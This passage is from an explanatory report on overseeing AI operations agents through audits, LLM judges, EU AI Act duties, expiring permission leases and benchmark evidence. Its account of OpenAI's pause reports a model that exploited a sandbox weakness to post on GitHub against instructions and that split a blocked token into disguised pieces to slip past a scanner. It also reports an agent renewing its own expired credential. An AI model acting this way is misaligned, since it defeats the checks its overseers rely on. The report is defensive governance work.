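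Random sampling is a poor way to find gradual drift. A sample of 100 would include an average of 0.5 of the ten threshold increases, and a reviewer who saw one would think a 5% change was reasonable. To find drift, software has to group all the changes to each setting and list the settings that have moved furthest from their baselines. People can then review that list, which may be short even if the agent has made many changes.

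### Google's evaluation pipeline

Google has published the most detailed account of how an operator evaluates an operations agent at scale. It stores the trace of every run of AI Operator, its agent for making changes, in a database. To judge a trace, Google uses what its engineers did in past incidents as the standard for a good response. A tool called IRM-Analyzer reconstructs each engineer's steps in order from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands.

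Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort the resulting examples by quality:

- Bronze examples have labels that software assigned by rules of thumb.
- Silver examples also come from software, but Google has measured their reliability against Gold and discards those below a minimum.
- Gold examples have been verified by a human expert.

Wrong labels distort the agent's score. Suppose the agent chooses the right repair in 95% of incidents, and 10% of the Bronze labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. The agent will match the label in only about 86% of incidents and look worse than it is. An inflated score is more dangerous. If the agent is right in 90% of incidents and the labelling software makes the same mistakes as the agent in the other 10%, the agent will score 100%.

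Google uses stratified sampling. It divides incidents into groups and sends some from each group to experts, so that rare kinds of incident reach a person, which a purely random sample would not guarantee. It collects further Gold labels from the engineers on call. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the incident software suggests which repair ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of work, but it may also let errors into the Gold set, because a tired engineer can accept a plausible suggestion without checking it.

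Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent real incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release new versions. Ordinary software scores the final repair and gives credit only if the agent names the exact action, such as the program and version to roll back. A general suggestion to "rollback" fails. A second language model, which Google calls an LLM judge, grades the agent's investigation by comparing its reasoning and tool calls with the Gold example.

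The nightly test measures how well the agent would handle known incidents, so it can't replace an audit of what the agent did in production. Google also uses the judge on the agent's production work. In one published example, the agent misdiagnosed a fault and failed to mitigate it, and the judge wrote a critique and filed a bug report with a plan for improving the agent.

### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

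A language model can read all 2,000 actions every month, which no team of experts will do. Its usefulness as an auditor depends on how many bad actions it misses, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often their language-model judge agrees with an expert.

Suppose 60 of the 2,000 actions are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. People then have 151 actions to read, 54 bad and 97 good, and the judge misses six bad ones. A random sample of 151 actions would include only about five bad ones on average.

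Now suppose half of the 60 bad actions come from a mistake that the judge also makes. Claude, for instance, has repeatedly mistaken the loss of a cache at Anthropic for a surge in demand, and a judge built on the same model might well approve the extra servers Claude recommends. If the judge passes all 30 of those actions and catches 90% of the other 30, it misses 33 in total. An operator who had tested the judge only on mistakes it doesn't share would expect it to miss six.

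A judge can also repeat a mistake it reads in the agent's text, as Anthropic's transcript monitor did when it mistook a real environment for a simulation. An operator could have the judge assess the actions and tool outputs first, and show it the agent's reasoning only after it has given a verdict.

Google's exact scoring of the final repair doesn't rely on a model's opinion, so it avoids the problem wherever a Gold label exists. For AI-written code, Google also requires strict isolation between the agent that writes a program and the one that tests or reviews it. Isolation prevents one from influencing the other, but two copies of a model can still make the same error independently. A judge from another developer should share fewer mistakes, but probably still some, because models learn from much of the same text.

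The best protection is to have experts review some of the actions that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. In the second example, the judge passed 1,876 actions, of which 33 were bad. A random sample of 100 of these would contain at least one bad action about 83% of the time. If the experts find no bad actions in the sample, the 3% bound applies as before, so some of the remaining actions may still be bad even though the judge passed them.

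### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant. *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the organisation using the system must also give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

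*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to meet Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and such logs miss them. For an operations agent, this would mean recording what the approving engineer had on screen and how long the decision took, since an approval after two seconds is poor evidence of a review.

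None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them. The start date for systems that the Act lists by use, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, it is 2 August 2028.

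These rules may never apply to many operations agents. The most relevant category covers safety components in critical infrastructure, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret it narrowly. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to prevent physical harm to people or property. A member state must also have formally identified the organisation using it as critical. Cloud and data centre companies can be identified this way, but a small firm that runs one web service probably won't be.

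In the Commission's draft examples, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, while systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not. An agent that restarts a web service seems closer to the second group. The comparison is imperfect, because the draft excludes a system for optimising road traffic partly because it does not directly trigger changes, and an operations agent may trigger them. An agent that can switch off a data centre's cooling would be much harder to exclude from the high-risk category.

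The amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. But they include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if it would otherwise be excluded. An agent that maintains an online shop and one that maintains a hospital's computers could therefore face different rules, even though both mainly restart programs.

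The Commission published its draft guidelines in May, before the amendments were final, and the text may change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Under a transitional rule, the Act will not cover high-risk systems of this kind that were in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent every few months would have to decide each time whether the new model counts as a significant change.

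## When should permission to act expire, and what should renew it?

An audit can reveal a month of mistakes, but it doesn't revoke the permission that allowed them. The sample mandate for prod-api, the example web service, therefore expires on Friday at 08:00 unless the service's owner renews it. If the owner doesn't renew it because they are ill, have left the company or have forgotten that the agent exists, the agent can't change anything after that time.

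Engineers call this kind of permission a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines it as an agreement that grants certain rights over something until a set time. The paper addresses a different problem, in which many workstations keep their own copies of files from a central server. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server needs its approval before anyone can change the original. If the workstation crashes, the server waits until the lease expires and then allows the change. With a ten-second lease, a crashed workstation delays other users' changes by at most ten seconds.

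Leases are useful for agents because the server can end the lease without reaching the workstation. The lease ends even if an order to stop never arrives or nobody is there to give one. But leases depend on clocks, and Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder whose clock runs slow may carry on after its lease has ended. The system that carries out an agent's changes should therefore check the time itself.

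### Credentials, tasks and general autonomy

An operations agent holds several kinds of permission, which should end at different times. The lengths in this table are suggestions.

| Permission | Length | What its end prevents | What should renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Minutes, or a single use | Someone using a stolen copy later | Software outside the agent, while the task lasts |
| Authority for one task | Until the incident closes | The agent making further changes afterwards | Nothing, because a new incident needs a new grant |
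| General autonomy | Hours to weeks | The agent acting alone on the strength of old evidence | The service's owner |

A short-lived credential limits an agent very little if software replaces it every ten minutes for a year. It limits the agent even less if the agent can replace it, as Microsoft's agent did with its expired GitHub token. Microsoft now renews credentials outside the agent's machine and ends the agent's authority for each task when the task ends. But the agent gets new authority for every new incident, so it could still act alone for years. Unless its general autonomy also has an end date, nobody has to consider whether it should.

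### How long should a lease last?

If an agent makes 30 changes an hour, a 24-hour lease allows 720 changes before anyone reviews them. A one-hour lease reduces that to 30 but requires 24 reviews a day.

To compare the two, an owner needs to estimate how long a review takes and how much repair work a late one causes. In this invented example, a review takes 15 minutes and the agent makes 30 changes an hour. About once every 30 days something goes wrong with the agent, and all its changes are bad until the next review, which always detects the problem. Each bad change takes six minutes to repair. With a lease of L hours, the problem lasts L/2 hours on average and produces 15L bad changes. Repairing them takes 90L minutes every 30 days, or 3L minutes a day. Reviews take 360/L minutes a day.

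| Lease | Changes before a review | Reviewing, minutes a day | Repairs, minutes a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 360 | 3 | 363 |
| 4 hours | 120 | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| 12 hours | 360 | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| 24 hours | 720 | 15 | 72 | 87 |
| 1 week | 5,040 | 2 | 504 | 506 |

The total is lowest when its two parts are equal, at L = √(360/3), or about 11 hours. Because of the square root, the best lease would only halve if the agent went wrong four times as often. If each bad change took an hour to repair, the best lease would be about three and a half hours.

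Reviews also miss problems. If each review had only a 50% chance of detecting the problem, bad changes would continue for three times as long on average, and the best lease length would fall to about six hours. If the owner schedules more reviews in response, people may do each one less carefully.

Gray and Cheriton could use much shorter leases because renewing one took only a message between computers. In their measurements, a ten-second lease increased server load by less than 5% compared with a permanent one. An operator can get some of the same benefit by placing a short lease inside a long one. Software renews a five-minute lease as long as the monitoring works and an engineer is on call, but it can't extend the agent's permission past the date the owner set. If the monitoring fails, an agent making 30 changes an hour makes two or three more and then stops. The operator can stop every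 agent by stopping the renewals. Gray and Cheriton proposed this method for files that many workstations share because it avoids contacting each workstation.

### A limit on actions as well as time

The table is based on a steady 30 changes an hour, but an agent can speed up sharply. If it got stuck in a loop and made 300 changes an hour, a 12-hour lease would allow 3,600 changes instead of the expected 360. A lease that expired after 12 hours or 450 changes, whichever came first, would stop the loop after 90 minutes.

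A limit on the number of actions doesn't work alone either. An agent that makes two changes a week would take more than four years to make 450, and by then the service and the model would probably both be different.

The allowance is most likely to run out during a large outage, when the agent is busiest and the owner may want its help most. The owner could then grant another 50 changes after a quick look at the agent's recent actions. Counting every change equally is also crude, because a mistaken database failover does far more damage than a needless restart. Dangerous operations could have their own small allowance, such as one failover per lease.

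### When a lease ends during a change

Suppose an agent is updating ten copies of the prod-api service, and its permission expires after the sixth. The platform could finish the update, return the six updated copies to the old version, or leave the service with six new copies and four old ones.

Freezing is the simplest choice and gives an engineer time to look. It is safe if the two versions work side by side, but it could be the worst choice if the new version saves data in a form that the old one can't read. In that case, undoing the change is better if the new version hasn't saved any such data yet. If it has, finishing the change may be the only safe option. The owner should choose one of these options for each type of change before the agent starts one, and the platform should carry it out, because the agent will no longer have permission to act.

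It is better not to start a change that might outlast the lease. If a change takes up to ten minutes and undoing it takes another ten, the gateway can refuse to start it in the last 20 minutes of the lease. It should also leave a margin for delays and clock errors. Gray and Cheriton subtract allowances for both when they calculate how long a holder can safely use its lease.

### Refusing late commands

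A command can arrive after the lease that authorized it has expired. Kleppmann (2016), writing about the locks that computers use to take turns at a shared resource, describes a program that freezes while it holds a lease. The lease expires, a second program takes over, and the first then resumes and overwrites the second one's work. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the command, as in an incident at GitHub where messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

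Kleppmann proposes numbering the leases. The first program's lease is number 33 and the second's is 34, and each program sends its number, called a fencing token, with every command. Once the storage system has processed a command numbered 34, it rejects any command numbered 33. This method works only if each new lease gets a higher number and the storage system itself checks the numbers.

Fencing alone doesn't block a late command from an expired agent if nobody takes over the lease. The storage system has received no number higher than that agent's 33, so it would still accept the command. As soon as the lease ends, the platform can instruct the storage system to refuse number 33. The storage system should also have the lease's expiry time, in case that instruction arrives late too.

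AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a serious failure of this kind in October 2025, caused by conventional automation rather than an AI agent. Several copies of a program update the internet addresses at which customers' software finds DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. Before applying a plan for those addresses, each copy checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. After making this check, one copy was delayed for so long that another applied a newer plan, which the delayed copy then overwrote with its older one. A clean-up process deleted the older plan, which removed all the service's addresses in the affected region.

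The deletion left the system in a state that the automation could not repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand. Customers saw errors for almost three hours. If the address system had compared plan numbers at every write, it would probably have rejected the old plan. AWS switched the automation off worldwide and said it would fix the timing fault and add protections before turning it on again.

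### When many leases expire at once

Leases made the same outage longer. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire when it failed. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart the management software. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

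An operator with hundreds of agents could have the same problem if every lease ended on Friday at 08:00. Spreading the end dates over the week would help, as would keeping the renewal system independent of the services the agents repair.

In this case, customers' machines that were already running stayed healthy, because an expired lease blocked only new changes to them. An agent whose lease has ended should likewise lose permission to change a service but continue to read metrics and report. Losing that permission may still cause a fault, for instance if a leaking program has come to depend on the agent's restarts. Leases should therefore end during working hours, after a warning to the owner.

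### Does success on single incidents justify continuous operation?

An owner deciding on a renewal will mostly have evidence about single incidents. The best agent in SREGym mitigated 78.5% of the faults it faced one at a time. *SRE-Marathon*, a benchmark from September 2026, tests agents on overlapping faults in three practice applications. About 60 faults arrive at a rising rate in the first hour of a 90-minute run, and nobody tells the agent when one begins. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11.

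For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point if it groups the alerts into the right incident, another third if it also names the faulty service and the cause, and the last third if it then repairs the fault. The total is scaled to 100 and halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets. An agent that grouped every alert correctly and did nothing else would score 33.

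The best of ten methods scored 41.3. "Harm to users" in the table is the number of failed and slow requests, as a percentage of the number when nobody intervened.

| Method and model | Score | Faults repaired | Intervention risk | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 0.014 | 92% |
| Fixed runbook, no language model | 33.5 | 2.4% | 0.028 | 111% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 25.4 | 0.6% | 0.217 | 87% |
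| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 0.015 | 151% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 0% | 0.349 | 101% |

Keep-agent groups alerts by fixed rules and uses a language model to write a repair plan, while ReAct lets the model choose every step. The runbook, a table of alerts and actions, came second overall. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. When agents acted, usually more than half of their actions targeted a faulty service, so they mostly failed by choosing the wrong remedy.

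Some methods appear to have left users worse off than having no agent, but the measure is noisy. The OpsMem agent scored 124% with Kimi K2.5, although it took only five actions across three runs, too few to explain much extra harm.

Intervention risk is the share of actions that were forbidden or fell outside the services the incident could have affected. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, so ReAct's risk scores of 0.217 and 0.349 come entirely from changes to services unrelated to the incident it cited. In three runs on one application with different sets of faults, ReAct's risk was 0.136, 0.250 and 0.593. An owner who had seen only the first run would have badly underestimated the risk in the third.

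*SRE-Marathon* credits an agent with a recovery only if the symptom disappears after the agent acts and stays away until the benchmark removes the fault. If a restart helps for two minutes and the symptom then returns, the agent gets no credit. If no symptom ever appeared, the benchmark instead checks that the agent corrected the faulty code or setting.

The schedule makes repair very hard. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes, and the agent runs every two minutes with 110 seconds to work, so it gets between two and six chances. In one run, Claude Code reached the right rollback only after three failed attempts, two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, and the repair had no time to take effect. ReAct repaired 50% of faults when there were only five, each left in place until the end of the run, and 18% when there were ten. Those runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't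 isolate the effect of overlapping faults. The researchers tested cheaper models instead of the most capable ones, which may do better.

The low repair rates therefore make a good record on single incidents weak evidence that an agent can run a service continuously, but they don't prove that agents can't. Even a perfect score would come from 90-minute runs, and a 30-day lease is 480 times as long. Ninety minutes is too short to capture a slow memory leak, a gradual drift in alert thresholds or a change of model.

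### What should a renewal depend on?

| Evidence since the last renewal | Supports renewal | Supports narrowing or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Experts found no serious error | A serious error whose cause nobody has fixed |
| Recurrence | Repaired faults stayed away | The same fault returned, or the agent had to keep intervening |
| Use | The agent used the permission and the service recovered | The agent never used it |
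| Model, instructions and memory | The same as when last tested | Any of them changed |
| Tools | The same operations as before | A tool gained new operations |
| Service | The same design and similar traffic | A new database, or twice the traffic |

An unused permission can still lead to damage, and the owner has no evidence that the agent uses it well. Removing it usually does no harm. Emergency permissions, such as switching traffic to a standby copy when nobody answers, are an exception because the agent should rarely need them. The owner can test such a permission in a planned exercise and renew it based on the results.

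A clean record may also be too short to show that an agent is reliable. If an agent has restarted a service 12 times without a mistake, the owner can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 22%. That limit may be good enough for a restart, but hardly for a database failover.

Changing the model can make an agent's record irrelevant. In *SRE-Marathon*, replacing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna lowered Keep-agent's score from 41.3 to 31.3 but raised the score of another method, COCA, from 19.6 to 28.0. The rest of each agent stayed the same, and the owner could not have predicted whether the score would rise or fall. The agent's memory needs similar care, because an old case stored there led Microsoft's agent to shut down a virtual machine by mistake.

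A change like this should end the lease immediately, even if its expiry date hasn't passed. The agent can return to proposing changes for a person to approve until it passes its tests again. Software can detect most of these changes by storing a fingerprint of the model version, the instructions and each tool's list of operations, and checking before every action that the fingerprint still matches. This would also catch a tool server that adds operations after an administrator has approved it.

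### Google's criteria for more autonomy

Google has rules for the opposite decision, whether to let an agent do more. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a different requirement for each step up its autonomy scale:

- To reach L1, where software investigates, it is often enough that the tools exist and engineers use them.
- To reach L2, where software acts after a person approves, the agent must reliably propose correct actions and have a safe way to carry them out.
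- To reach L3, where it acts alone, it must show high precision and have robust safety controls. The standard rises with the risk of acting unsupervised.
- To reach L4, it must handle complex incidents from beginning to end, including those that need several steps.

Google raises an agent to L3 or L4 only for specific, well-bounded scenarios, such as a local capacity shortage. The agent must first show "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against examples that human experts have verified. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the required success rate or number of incidents.

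To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, an operator needs 59 successes in a row. To be equally confident of a success rate of at least 99%, it needs 299. Google may collect these quickly, but a small company that sees a certain fault twice a month would need about two and a half years to reach 59. It could replay old incidents to gather evidence faster, or keep approving that repair by hand.

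Success at L2 can also be misleading, because engineers reject some bad proposals before they do harm. An operator should count each of these rejected proposals as a failure when deciding on L3. Google's nightly tests avoid this problem by scoring the agent's own answer, but they use known incidents. The results from SRE-Marathon suggest that success on known incidents may not carry over when six faults occur at once.

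Google can withdraw L3 when something looks wrong, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention no scheduled expiry date. Google's nightly tests make this less of a problem there than it would be elsewhere. An operator without such tests could easily have an agent acting alone in December based on results from January.

### OpenAI's pause and restoration

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew an internal model's permission and later granted it again. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and only a limited group of staff could use it. It was not an operations agent, but OpenAI had to make the same kind of decision.

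In one task, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. Each step could pass a check that examined one action at a time.

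OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. It also made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

Before restoring limited, monitored access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

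This example has most of what a re-authorisation needs: a complete halt, changes aimed at the observed failures, a test based on those failures, and a narrow permission afterwards. The evidence that the safeguards worked is limited, because OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. Some failures may therefore have been absent for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

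The label "low severity" is also questionable. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but on a production server the same command could cause an outage. An operator should therefore judge a missed action by the damage it could have done.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't contradict what OpenAI said about internal use, but OpenAI had taken eight days to notice it, which is a reason to be cautious when a company says it has seen no further problems. OpenAI also judged its own evidence, and its account gives no end date for the restored access.

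### Renewal by habit

A lease gives no protection if its renewal is automatic in practice. Gray and Cheriton noticed that a workstation in their file system could renew its leases early to save time later, but that an idle one would then keep renewing leases on files nobody was using. An owner who clicks "renew" every Friday out of habit can likewise extend permission that an agent no longer needs.

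The renewal form can make it harder to renew permissions without reviewing them. If it starts empty, the owner has to select each permission again, and anything left out lapses. The form should also list changes since the last renewal at the top, such as a new model or a recurring fault, so that the owner reads them first. If the evidence for renewal isn't ready in time, a single 24-hour extension is better than a full renewal, and a second extension should need another person's agreement.

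An owner with 40 agents whose permissions expire weekly would spend ten hours a week on 15-minute reviews, and would soon start to skim them. Giving read-only agents longer permissions would leave more time to review the agents that can change production. Operators can also track how reviews turn out. If owners have approved 200 renewals in a row without narrowing one, they are more likely to be skimming the reviews than to have excellent agents.

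### Who should decide?

The service's owner is usually the best person to decide whether to renew the agent's permission, because the owner answers for outages and knows how much error budget remains. The team that built the agent wants people to use it, so it should supply evidence but not make the decision. Engineers on call know the agent's mistakes best, but they are woken less often when it works alone, so their objections should count for more than their approval.

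The agent should provide its records for the renewal decision but have no other part in it. It must not be able to extend its own permission, edit the evidence or choose its reviewers. If the permission covers actions that could take down several services, a second reviewer should come from a team that doesn't benefit from the agent.

Withdrawing permission should be much easier than restoring it. Any engineer on call should be able to end a lease at once without giving a reason, since ending one by mistake usually just creates some extra manual work. Only the service's owner or a named deputy should be able to start a new one. If both have left the company, the agent should stay in read-only mode until the service has a new owner.
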